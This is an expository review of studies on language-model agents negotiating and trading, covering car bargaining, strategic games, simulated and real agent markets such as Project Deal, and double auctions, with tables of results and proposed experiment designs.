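Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language models this kind of knowledge and measured which side gained. Copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, played a car buyer and a car seller. They negotiated over ten terms, including price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model and warranty. Each side valued a contract x by

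U(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ₂₀φ₂₀(x),

where the φs are 20 numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the contract, and the θs are private weights, drawn at random for each negotiation. The researchers rescaled the result so that 0 is the worst contract a side could sign and 1 is its ideal.

An informed agent received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt also explained how to use the list to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed most. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

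| Who knows the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's score fell by 0.044, or 1.7 standard errors, so the loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Informing only the buyer changed little. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score (by 0.070) but not the seller's.

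More negotiations also failed when only the seller was informed. The scores probably cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment. If failed negotiations count as 0, informing only the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's (from 0.57 to 0.56).

In the Coloured Trails simulations, a first-order agent also adjusted its offers to its partner's wishes and left the partner most of the benefit. That agent calculated its best response correctly, so a result like the informed seller's doesn't by itself prove poor reasoning.

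### What the agents knew and what they did

Cosentino and colleagues had a language model identify the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers were over 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation. Since their prompts contained the answers, this mostly shows that they took them into account. But uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they inferred something from the conversation.

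The researchers then calculated two numbers for each new offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's last offer, and d_f is +1 or −1, depending on which way the agent believes the other side wants term f to move. A positive c means the agent conceded something it believed the other side wanted. The second number, g, measures whether the same offer improved the agent's own K most important terms. A skilled bargainer would usually combine a positive c with a positive g. When these agents conceded, g was mostly near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get less for its concessions.

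This test misses favours that the other side returns a turn later, but the final contracts suggest that sellers rarely received any. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave in on the model or interior got prices within $1,000, on average, of those who didn't.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price named and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial number. However, they didn't vary the opening price themselves, and the prompts they print sort even an agent's own preferences into three tiers without giving the numerical weights. A seller with a price weight of 0.62 and one with 0.9 would both read that price is critical, so they would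 have little reason to bargain differently. The prompts also contained a sample offer of $35,000, which may have influenced the opening prices.

The prompts may also have encouraged concessions. In them, the researchers told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away value was better than none, and they set that value at the worst possible contract. This applied to buyers and sellers alike, so it doesn't explain why sellers conceded more.

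### One negotiation turn by turn

In trial 12, the seller's largest weights were 0.62 for a higher price, 0.38 for selling a Sedan and 0.28 for an annual service plan. Before making any offer, the informed buyer noted all three. It also noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in and the down payment, and planned to push for better terms on those two.

The weights show how much more it could have asked for. The seller's price range ran from $25,000 to $55,000, so each extra $1,000 added 0.62/30, or about 0.021, to the seller's utility. Selling a Sedan was therefore worth at least as much to the seller as an extra $18,000 in price, and the service plan at least as much as an extra $13,500.

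The offers in the table are hypothetical, but they use these weights and follow the pattern in the results. Suppose the buyer would pay $3,000 more for an SUV than for a Sedan and doesn't care about the service plan. The last two columns show, in thousands of dollars, how much each side gains or loses compared with the buyer's first offer.

| Turn | Offer | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, buyer | SUV, no service plan, $33,000 | 0 | 0 |
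| 2, seller | Sedan, annual service, $37,000 | −7 | +35.5 |
| 3, buyer | Sedan, no service plan, $33,000 | −3 | +18 |
| 4, seller | Sedan, annual service, $35,000 | −5 | +33.5 |
| 5, buyer (accepted) | Sedan, annual service, $34,000 | −4 | +32.5 |

The buyer knows that the seller wants a Sedan and a service plan, and it concedes them one at a time. At turn 3 it could have offered both for $25,000, the lowest price the seller could take. The buyer would have been $5,000 better off than with its first offer, and the seller still $23,500 better off. The list didn't reveal these amounts, and the word "critical" next to the price may have suggested that the model mattered less. But the buyer could have asked for a large discount and then reduced its demand step by step.

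### Requiring an explicit trade

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a template. Before each offer, both agents had to write down what they would concede, what they wanted in return, and how the two fitted together.

In one of these negotiations, the buyer offered at turn 11 to set the down payment at 15% in exchange for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. At turn 12, the seller offered to include accessories but wanted the allowance returned to $5,000. Under the rules, terms that an agent doesn't mention carry over from the last offer, so the seller kept the buyer's concession on the down payment and cancelled what the buyer had asked for in return. Each plan made sense for one turn, but neither agent made its concession depend on the other's answer.

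With the template, the share of informed pairs that reached no deal rose from 13% to 20%, a difference that could be chance, and their contracts came no closer to being efficient. With information alone, the average distance from an efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053, so the agents used their knowledge to find better deals for the pair, but not for the side that had it.

### From observation to belief to action

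Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) to see where this process fails. The models played repeated two-action games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word.

The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict a hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy, from a language model's internal activations. They applied the probe just before the language model chose its action. They also asked the language model for the same fact in words. In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the language model's answer.

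The probes also show where beliefs become unreliable. When the prompt described two types of opponent with different strategies, probes on the larger models identified the right type over 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in two kinds of round. Beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between the actual changes in belief and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama 3.1, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the activations. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between, but they didn't test it.

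The larger loss came from how the models acted on their beliefs. In about 95% of the two-action games, a best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama 3.1 scored 34, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have scored about 97. One cause was that the models favored the letter A and often gave B much too low a probability when B was the better action.

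Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the rate for gpt-oss was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions more, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

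These results partly measure a simpler skill than using beliefs. If the payoffs are drawn independently at random, then in half of all two-action games one action is better whatever the opponent does, so mistakes in those games are failures to compare payoffs. A probe trained only on the game's history also predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as one trained on the activations. A short program that counted the opponent's moves and calculated the best response would therefore probably have beaten all three models.

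The prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, while a bargaining agent can usually reason before it makes an offer. Newer models also do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. The car contract has 810 possible combinations of model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories, not counting price.

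### Prompts that ask for the other side's view

If a model doesn't use what it knows, a developer can instruct it to consider the other side before it acts. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on six models in 2,700 ultimatum games over $10, each lasting up to five rounds. In the paper's terms, a zero-order prompt tells an agent to reflect on its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and a first-order prompt tells it to reflect on the other player's. A third prompt combines the two. Each agent was also told to be greedy, fair or selfless.

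The researchers measured how far the agents' behaviour was from what would be expected of people with those attitudes. The first-order prompt reduced the deviation of opening proposals by 0.16 compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but asking for no reasoning reduced it almost as much, by 0.14. The combined prompt brought decisions to accept an offer closest to the expected human behaviour. Most of the prompts' effects disappeared in a further analysis that allowed for similarities between games with the same set-up.

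The study therefore gives little support to the idea that perspective-taking gives an agent bargaining power. Being closer to human norms doesn't necessarily mean getting a better deal, and both players in a game used the same type of prompt, so neither had an advantage to exploit. In a related finding, agents told to be greedy chose a greedy strategy for their opening proposal in 896 of 899 games, but settled for 60% to 64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, and they suspect that training for cooperation keeps models from fully carrying out such strategies.

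### A module that tracks preferences

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a negotiation benchmark that uses exercises from business school courses. Its "pro" agents are language models with two extra modules. One tracks the negotiation and infers what the partner wants, and the other sets goals and tactics for each round.

Two copies of each model bargained with each other in a job negotiation over several issues. The scores below are their joint gain as a share of the maximum. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the remaining gap to the maximum the modules closed.

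| Model | Without modules | With modules | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 22% |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 74% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 | 58% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 43% |

For comparison, 23 pairs of business students averaged 0.874. GPT-5 had little to gain because it already scored close to the maximum, but the modules also closed a smaller share of its remaining gap. Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and gained ten times as much, so the largest gains didn't simply go to the oldest models. The scores are for both modules together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from tracking the partner's preferences.

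A larger joint gain can still leave one side with poor terms. Zhu and colleagues tested one side's terms more directly by having GPT-5 negotiate a property price with trained students, with or without the modules. GPT-5 took 60% of the available gain on average. Its share was somewhat larger with the modules, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 with the modules took 46%, not significantly less than the students, who had received extra coaching just beforehand.

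The modules can also make a model less accurate. In negotiations with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct calculations fell from 80% to 57% with the modules, perhaps because they added text to an already long prompt.

### Bayesian agents that expect refusals

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google DeepMind and university researchers, compared language models with people and with a program that calculates its offers. Three players trade coloured chips, and each knows only what the chips are worth to itself. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player's value for every other colour is random, between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing trades, nine in total, and the other two accept or refuse each one.

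The researchers ran the same games with 216 people, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent picks the trade that maximises

P(at least one player accepts) × its own gain.

It assumes that others immediately accept any trade that benefits them. After each reply, it rules out the values inconsistent with it. It doesn't consider what others learn from its offers, so it uses only about one step of reasoning.

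Suppose such an agent values blue chips at $0.20 and knows nothing yet about the other two players. If it asks for one green chip per blue chip, someone will accept with 80% probability, and its expected gain is $0.24 per chip. If it asks for $0.65 worth of green chips instead, the probability falls to 63%, but the expected gain rises to $0.28. If both players refuse, the agent also learns that neither values blue chips above $0.65, which helps it set the next price.

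Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum total gain, even though other players often refused their proposals. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other copies of the same model usually accepted. A second prompt, which made the models generate several proposals and choose among them, didn't improve the results much.

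Every group contained only one type of player, so the Bayesian agents didn't take this money from the language models or from people. The study therefore doesn't show how they would do against either, though Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher negotiator could exploit the language models' concessions. The Bayesian agents also knew the range of possible values and the exact rules, an advantage that real negotiators lack.

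### Where the studies conflict

The modules in PieArena helped most models, while the trade template, the decoded beliefs and the second prompt in the chip game brought no reliable improvement. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. The gains in PieArena are joint gains, and in the car negotiations, knowing the other side's preferences also led to more efficient contracts. Neither study shows that an agent gets a reliably larger share by understanding its counterparty better.

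The type of game explains another conflict. GPT-5 did well against students when only the price was at stake, where an agent mainly has to hold its position. It had no clear advantage when there were several issues, where an agent has to work out which concessions matter little to it and make each one conditional. Differences in how the students were coached may also have contributed.

Model generation matters as well, and PieArena suggests one reason. Without the modules, GPT-4.1 calculated correctly in 5% of cases, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. An agent that can't calculate what a contract is worth to it can't tell how much value a concession gives up, however well it understands the other side. The agents in the car study had a similar problem because their prompts described preferences without weights. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the car negotiations with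 a newer model and including the weights in some of the prompts.

A developer could also leave the calculation to a separate program, as Qian and colleagues suggest. The program would estimate the other side's preferences and score possible contracts, and the language model would handle the conversation. The developer could test whether this gets an agent better terms by adding the program to one side only and comparing that side's payoff with and without it. A failed negotiation would count as whatever that side gets by walking away.

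## Markets of AI agents: what weaker agents lose to stronger ones

When people let AI agents trade for them, one side will often have a weaker model than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what that side loses in a simulated consumer market. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices. A Toyota Camry, for example, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596.

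Both agents know the retail price. Only the seller's agent knows the wholesale price, and only the buyer's agent knows the buyer's budget, which ranges from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. The seller's agent must not sell below the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent must not exceed its budget. Nine models bargained over 50 of the products in every combination of buyer and seller, for up to 30 rounds.

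Zhu and colleagues then compared DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, with three weaker models. The last two columns of the table show the average discounts applied to the Camry.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Price of the Camry | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $26,147 | $4,551 |
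| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $25,624 | $4,028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.27% | $23,953 | $2,357 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.09% | $23,461 | $1,865 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |

Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weak sellers sold for 7% to 14% less. The loss is much larger as a share of the seller's profit. On the Camry, a seller represented by GPT-3.5 loses 81% of the profit that DeepSeek-R1 would have made. The averages cover only the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with all seven pairs of models, so they leave out any losses from failed negotiations.

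The choice of seller's agent mattered much more than the choice of buyer's agent. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer, so weak buyers got nearly the same discount as strong ones. Most of GPT-3.5's loss therefore came from its readiness to concede, and a buyer didn't need to predict its behavior well to benefit.

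A seller's total profit depends on how many deals it closes as well as the prices it gets. OpenAI's o3 was the best at resisting discounts, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, because it got good prices and often reached agreement.

### Losses that need no clever opponent

Some agents broke their users' price limits. Qwen2.5 7B went over budget in 11.8% of its negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% of its negotiations as a seller. GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3% and 5.8%. The other models, apart from Qwen2.5 14B, stayed below 3% on both counts. The best bargainers weren't always the most reliable. As a buyer, o3 went over budget in 2.7% of negotiations, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. A developer can prevent these losses with a few lines of code that block any payment above the limit, which takes far less compute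 than another level of reasoning.

Several buyers with a generous budget paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found that this often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then named a price close to the budget, and the buyer accepted. The seller used what it knew about the buyer, but it only had to base its price on a number it had just heard.

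Weak buyers with small budgets also kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until the negotiation reached the 30-round limit. This uses computing time that the user may have to pay for.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that buyers bargain less hard when they have more money, because the average discount was almost 9 percentage points lower with the largest budgets than with the smallest. However, part of this difference arises because a buyer with less than the retail price can't buy without a discount. A buyer whose budget for the Camry is $24,296, halfway between the wholesale and retail prices, needs a discount of at least 10% to buy it. A fairer test would compare only buyers who can afford the retail price.

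### More capability and more deliberation

Within the Qwen2.5 family, which the same study tested from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models also got better prices in both roles, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined the effect of capability more broadly in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, with more than 30 models and over 5,000 games in which agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a public budget. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

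More capable agents increased the joint surplus, but they also took more from weaker agents. Suppose, for illustration, that two weak agents create 60 units of value and get 30 each. If one user switches to a strong agent, the total might rise to 80, with 55 for the strong agent and 25 for the weak one. The user who kept the weak agent is then worse off, even though the market as a whole is more efficient. Zhang and colleagues find that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Differences in capability had a steadier effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games.

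They also varied the reasoning-token budget, which limits how much text a model can write while thinking before it answers. This is the closest available test of deliberation itself, because the model's training and knowledge stay the same. A larger budget did not reliably improve bargaining results.

This result counts against the idea that an agent can get better terms just by thinking longer. It is weaker evidence about depth of reasoning, because a model may spend the extra text on checking its sums, rewording its message or repeating a point. Deep reasoning may also need very little text. The sceptical seller's reasoning in the haggling example fits into a few sentences, and in Zhang and Sarkar's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out each step correctly but stopped one step too early. Letting it think longer wouldn't necessarily change where it stops.

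A stronger model may also cost more than it brings in. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models in five one-round games by their net gain, which apparently deducts the cost of running them. Granite 4.1 3B scored higher than Granite 4.1 30B in all five games, and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B. But one of the games was a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do, so reasoning about the other bidders doesn't help. In a negotiation over a car, the possible gain is much larger relative to the cost of running the model.

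### Project Deal: real goods and four parallel markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested stronger and weaker AI agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack chat without consulting their users.

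Four markets ran at once with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants later exchanged the goods in person. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models had differed, only after completing a survey.

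The table shows how results changed when Opus represented a participant instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
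| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so each of the two price differences is 12% to 13% of that. If the differences add up, an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. Anthropic warns that the estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals, since the agents chose their own trading partners.

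In two of the examples, Opus got a much higher price than Haiku for the same item. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Much of the gap in the ruby's sale price was already there in the asking prices. Opus may have asked for more because it predicted demand better, or simply because it had a better idea of what such a stone costs.

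If a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer both switch to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel out, and the estimated price rises by only $0.23. Each side still has a reason to switch, because staying with Haiku against an Opus agent costs about $2.50 per deal. If Opus costs an extra dollar per deal to run, both sides could end up paying that dollar and still trading at almost the same price.

The extra deals could make up for this if they were new trades, but there is no clear sign that they were. The four markets had 782 transactions in total, of which the real all-Opus market had 186 and the three simulated markets averaged about 199 each. Opus may have won some of its extra deals from Haiku agents in the same market.

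### Losses that users didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen ranked their Opus result higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

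A real user would find the loss even harder to notice. The participants saw the results of all four markets, while a user who sells a bike once for $38 never sees the $65 that another agent would have got. The earnings test by Alon and colleagues has the same limitation, because an offer of $35 for a ruby won't trigger it when the agent expects $40. A user could ask a second model to estimate a fair price before the sale.

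### Instructions and missing information

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly. The agents followed instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

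Earlier experiments found larger effects. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* that a model could win substantially more often by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate. Anthropic also notes some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. The models in the 2024 experiments were older and may have been easier to pressure. Project Deal was also a friendly, not especially competitive market among colleagues, so hard bargaining might gain more elsewhere.

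Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) compared the effects of models and instructions in a more controlled setting. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

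But Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited information about their own users. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten based on the interview. The agent put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as its user, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about two pairs in five wrong.

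A better model of the counterparty can't correct these errors. Suppose a user would value one book at $10 and another at $4, and the agent picks the right one 61% of the time. The user then gets $7.66 worth of book on average, and knowing the user's taste exactly would add $2.34. When the agent picks the wrong book, reasoning more deeply about the other side would only help it get that book. Similarly, an agent in Project Deal bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. For goods that depend on taste, asking the user a few more questions may help more than adding another level of reasoning about the counterparty.

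### When agents know each other's values

Although missing information about users can limit a market, giving agents information about the other traders can make it work less well. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers all name their prices at the same time.

Each auction has three buyers and three sellers, who each want to trade one unit of a good. Buyers know what the good is worth to them, and sellers know what it costs them. Each trader submits one price and cannot revise it. The auction then matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, the pair trades at the price halfway between the two. The auction ends at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

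In the coarse condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the full condition, they also knew every exact value and cost. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the traders achieved when all six ran on the same model.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
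| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The submitted prices still ranked the agents in nearly the right order. For GPT-5.1, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, the pairs formed by those prices could have produced over 99% of the possible gain. The trades failed because sellers asked for too much and buyers offered too little. With full information, sellers of every model set their prices further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The losses were greatest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade would have brought a large gain.

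A simplified auction with one buyer and one seller shows how reasoning about the other side could cause this. The good costs the seller 30 and is worth 90 to the buyer, and both know this. Suppose each leaves itself a margin of 10 at level 0, so the seller asks for 40 and the buyer bids 80. A level-1 seller expects a bid of 80, so it asks for 80, while a level-1 buyer expects the seller to ask for 40, so it bids 40.

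| Seller's level | Buyer's level | Asking price | Bid | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 30 |

The trade fails if both sides take one step of reasoning, but succeeds again if both take two. If only the buyer takes the second step, it correctly predicts the asking price of 80, and its best response is to pay it. The buyer then gains 10 and the seller gains 50, even though the buyer reasons more deeply, much as an agent that predicts a fixed demand in the Nash demand game gives in to it. None of this can happen if the traders don't know each other's values, because they can't tell how far they could push the price. Erdogan and colleagues didn't estimate how many steps the models used, so this is only one possible explanation for the failed trades.

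Full information also changed how two agents bargained over a single item. When only one offer and one response were possible, as in the ultimatum game, GPT-5.1 took almost everything when it moved first. A seller that made the offer got 97.3% of the gain with full information, compared with 68.8% when the agents knew only that a worthwhile price existed. A seller that responded got 0.4%. With six messages, the first mover's advantage shrank for several models, but Grok 4.7 sellers that moved first still took 98.7%.

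GPT-5.1 also seems to have timed its demands. In the six-message version, the fifth message is the last chance to make an offer, which the other side can then only accept or reject. With full information, GPT-5.1 made an offer at that point in 57% of negotiations, compared with 17% with coarse information. In about three quarters of these cases, it demanded a larger share than in its previous proposal. This suggests that it planned around the other side's last decision, although a single rule, such as asking for more at the end, would produce the same pattern.

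In a third setting, two agents traded several kinds of goods, and the effect of full information depended on the model. With full information, GPT-6 Sol's total gain fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly the best trades with coarse information, so exact values mainly helped it claim a larger share. In the markets that favoured the second agent, that agent gained 11 points while the first lost more than 22. Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing good trades, and exact values helped it find them. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, full information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol.

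The main experiments paired copies of the same model, so they don't measure what weak agents lose to strong ones. Erdogan and colleagues also tested all six pairings of four models, and the auctions again did worse with full information, by 5 to 15 points. These results average over which model played which role, so they don't show which model in each pair lost more.

A market can use exact values without these losses by giving them to a mediator. When a separate agent proposed trades that maximised the total gain, and both sides could refuse, full information led to nearly optimal results. A market operator could therefore collect exact values and keep them from the bargaining agents, as long as users trust the mediator.

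### Separating depth from capability

The markets provide direct evidence that stronger models did better partly for reasons other than how deeply they reasoned about other agents. GPT-3.5 conceded to almost everyone, weak models went over their own budgets, and Opus asked a higher price for the ruby before anyone had replied.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their models' bargaining scores with published test results. The scores correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.87 with a mathematics test and at 0.80 with a science test. This fits the idea that general capability explains most of the gap. But more capable models probably also reason more deeply about other agents, and with nine models at most, the correlations can't separate the two effects.

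The gap between Opus and Haiku therefore doesn't measure the value of reasoning more deeply about the other side. It doesn't set an upper limit on that value either, because deeper reasoning could have helped Opus in some deals and hurt it in others, as it hurt the DoM(2) receiver that faced a simple sender. The reasoning-token comparison holds the model constant but doesn't control what it reasons about. Mu and colleagues controlled this by fixing the number of prediction steps, but only in purely cooperative games.

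An experiment could separate reasoning depth from capability by combining that method with the design of Project Deal. It would randomly assign each participant's agent one of two models and a depth of zero, one or two, and run several parallel markets with the same goods for sale.

Several other things have to stay the same. All agents need the same information about their users and the same reasoning-token budget, and the shallower ones should make as many model calls as the deeper ones, using the spare calls to check their own calculations. A program should enforce the price limits for everyone. Otherwise a prompt about the counterparty might improve results just because it slows the model down. For any two of the three depths, the results can then be described by

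y = α + βM + γD + δMD,

where y is the user's gain (or the value of walking away, if the negotiation fails), M is 1 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker one, and D is 1 for the deeper agent and 0 for the shallower one. The value of the stronger model at the lower depth is β. The value of the extra depth is γ for the weaker model and γ + δ for the stronger one.

The researchers would also have to check that the agents reason at their assigned depth, since a language model may reason about its counterparty without being told to. They could first test the agents in games where each depth leads to a different action, such as Zhang and Sarkar's. Because models often fail to act on their information about the other side, a program should choose the offers some agents make, by calculating the best response to the model's prediction. If deeper reasoning helps only these agents, the predictions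 are useful but the models don't use them properly.

Some of the counterparties should be scripted to reason at depths the researchers know, because the value of an extra level of reasoning depends on how deeply the other side reasons. The experiment would also have to be larger than Project Deal, where the estimated effect of Opus on the price a buyer paid was $2.45, with a standard error of about $1. If an extra level of reasoning were worth half as much, detecting it with the same confidence would take roughly four times as many transactions, or more than 3,000.

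## Reading a cooperative move that may not be intended

An agent can know how deeply a counterparty reasons without knowing what it wants. Suppose a buyer's agent is negotiating a $20,000 contract for a year's supply of machine parts. The supplier's agent writes that it values the partnership, takes 2% off the price, and asks for the buyer's production schedule. A cooperative supplier would plan its deliveries around the schedule, which would save the buyer $1,000. An exploitative one would use the schedule to find the weeks when the buyer can't do without the parts, and charge $2,000 more in those weeks.

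The supplier's agent may intend the discount as cooperation or as bait to get the schedule. It may also have made a pricing error, or its language model may have learned in training to concede habitually.

### Signals, cues and cheap talk

An agent produces a signal because of its effect on the observer. A cue also informs the observer, but the agent doesn't produce it for that purpose. If a supplier's agent cuts the price to look cooperative, the discount is a signal, whether or not it is honest. If the agent cuts the price because the supplier's warehouse is full, the discount is a cue that the supplier has too much stock. A cue can lose its value once the agent producing it knows that others are reading it. For example, a supplier's agent that knows buyers take fast replies as a sign of eagerness can wait before replying.

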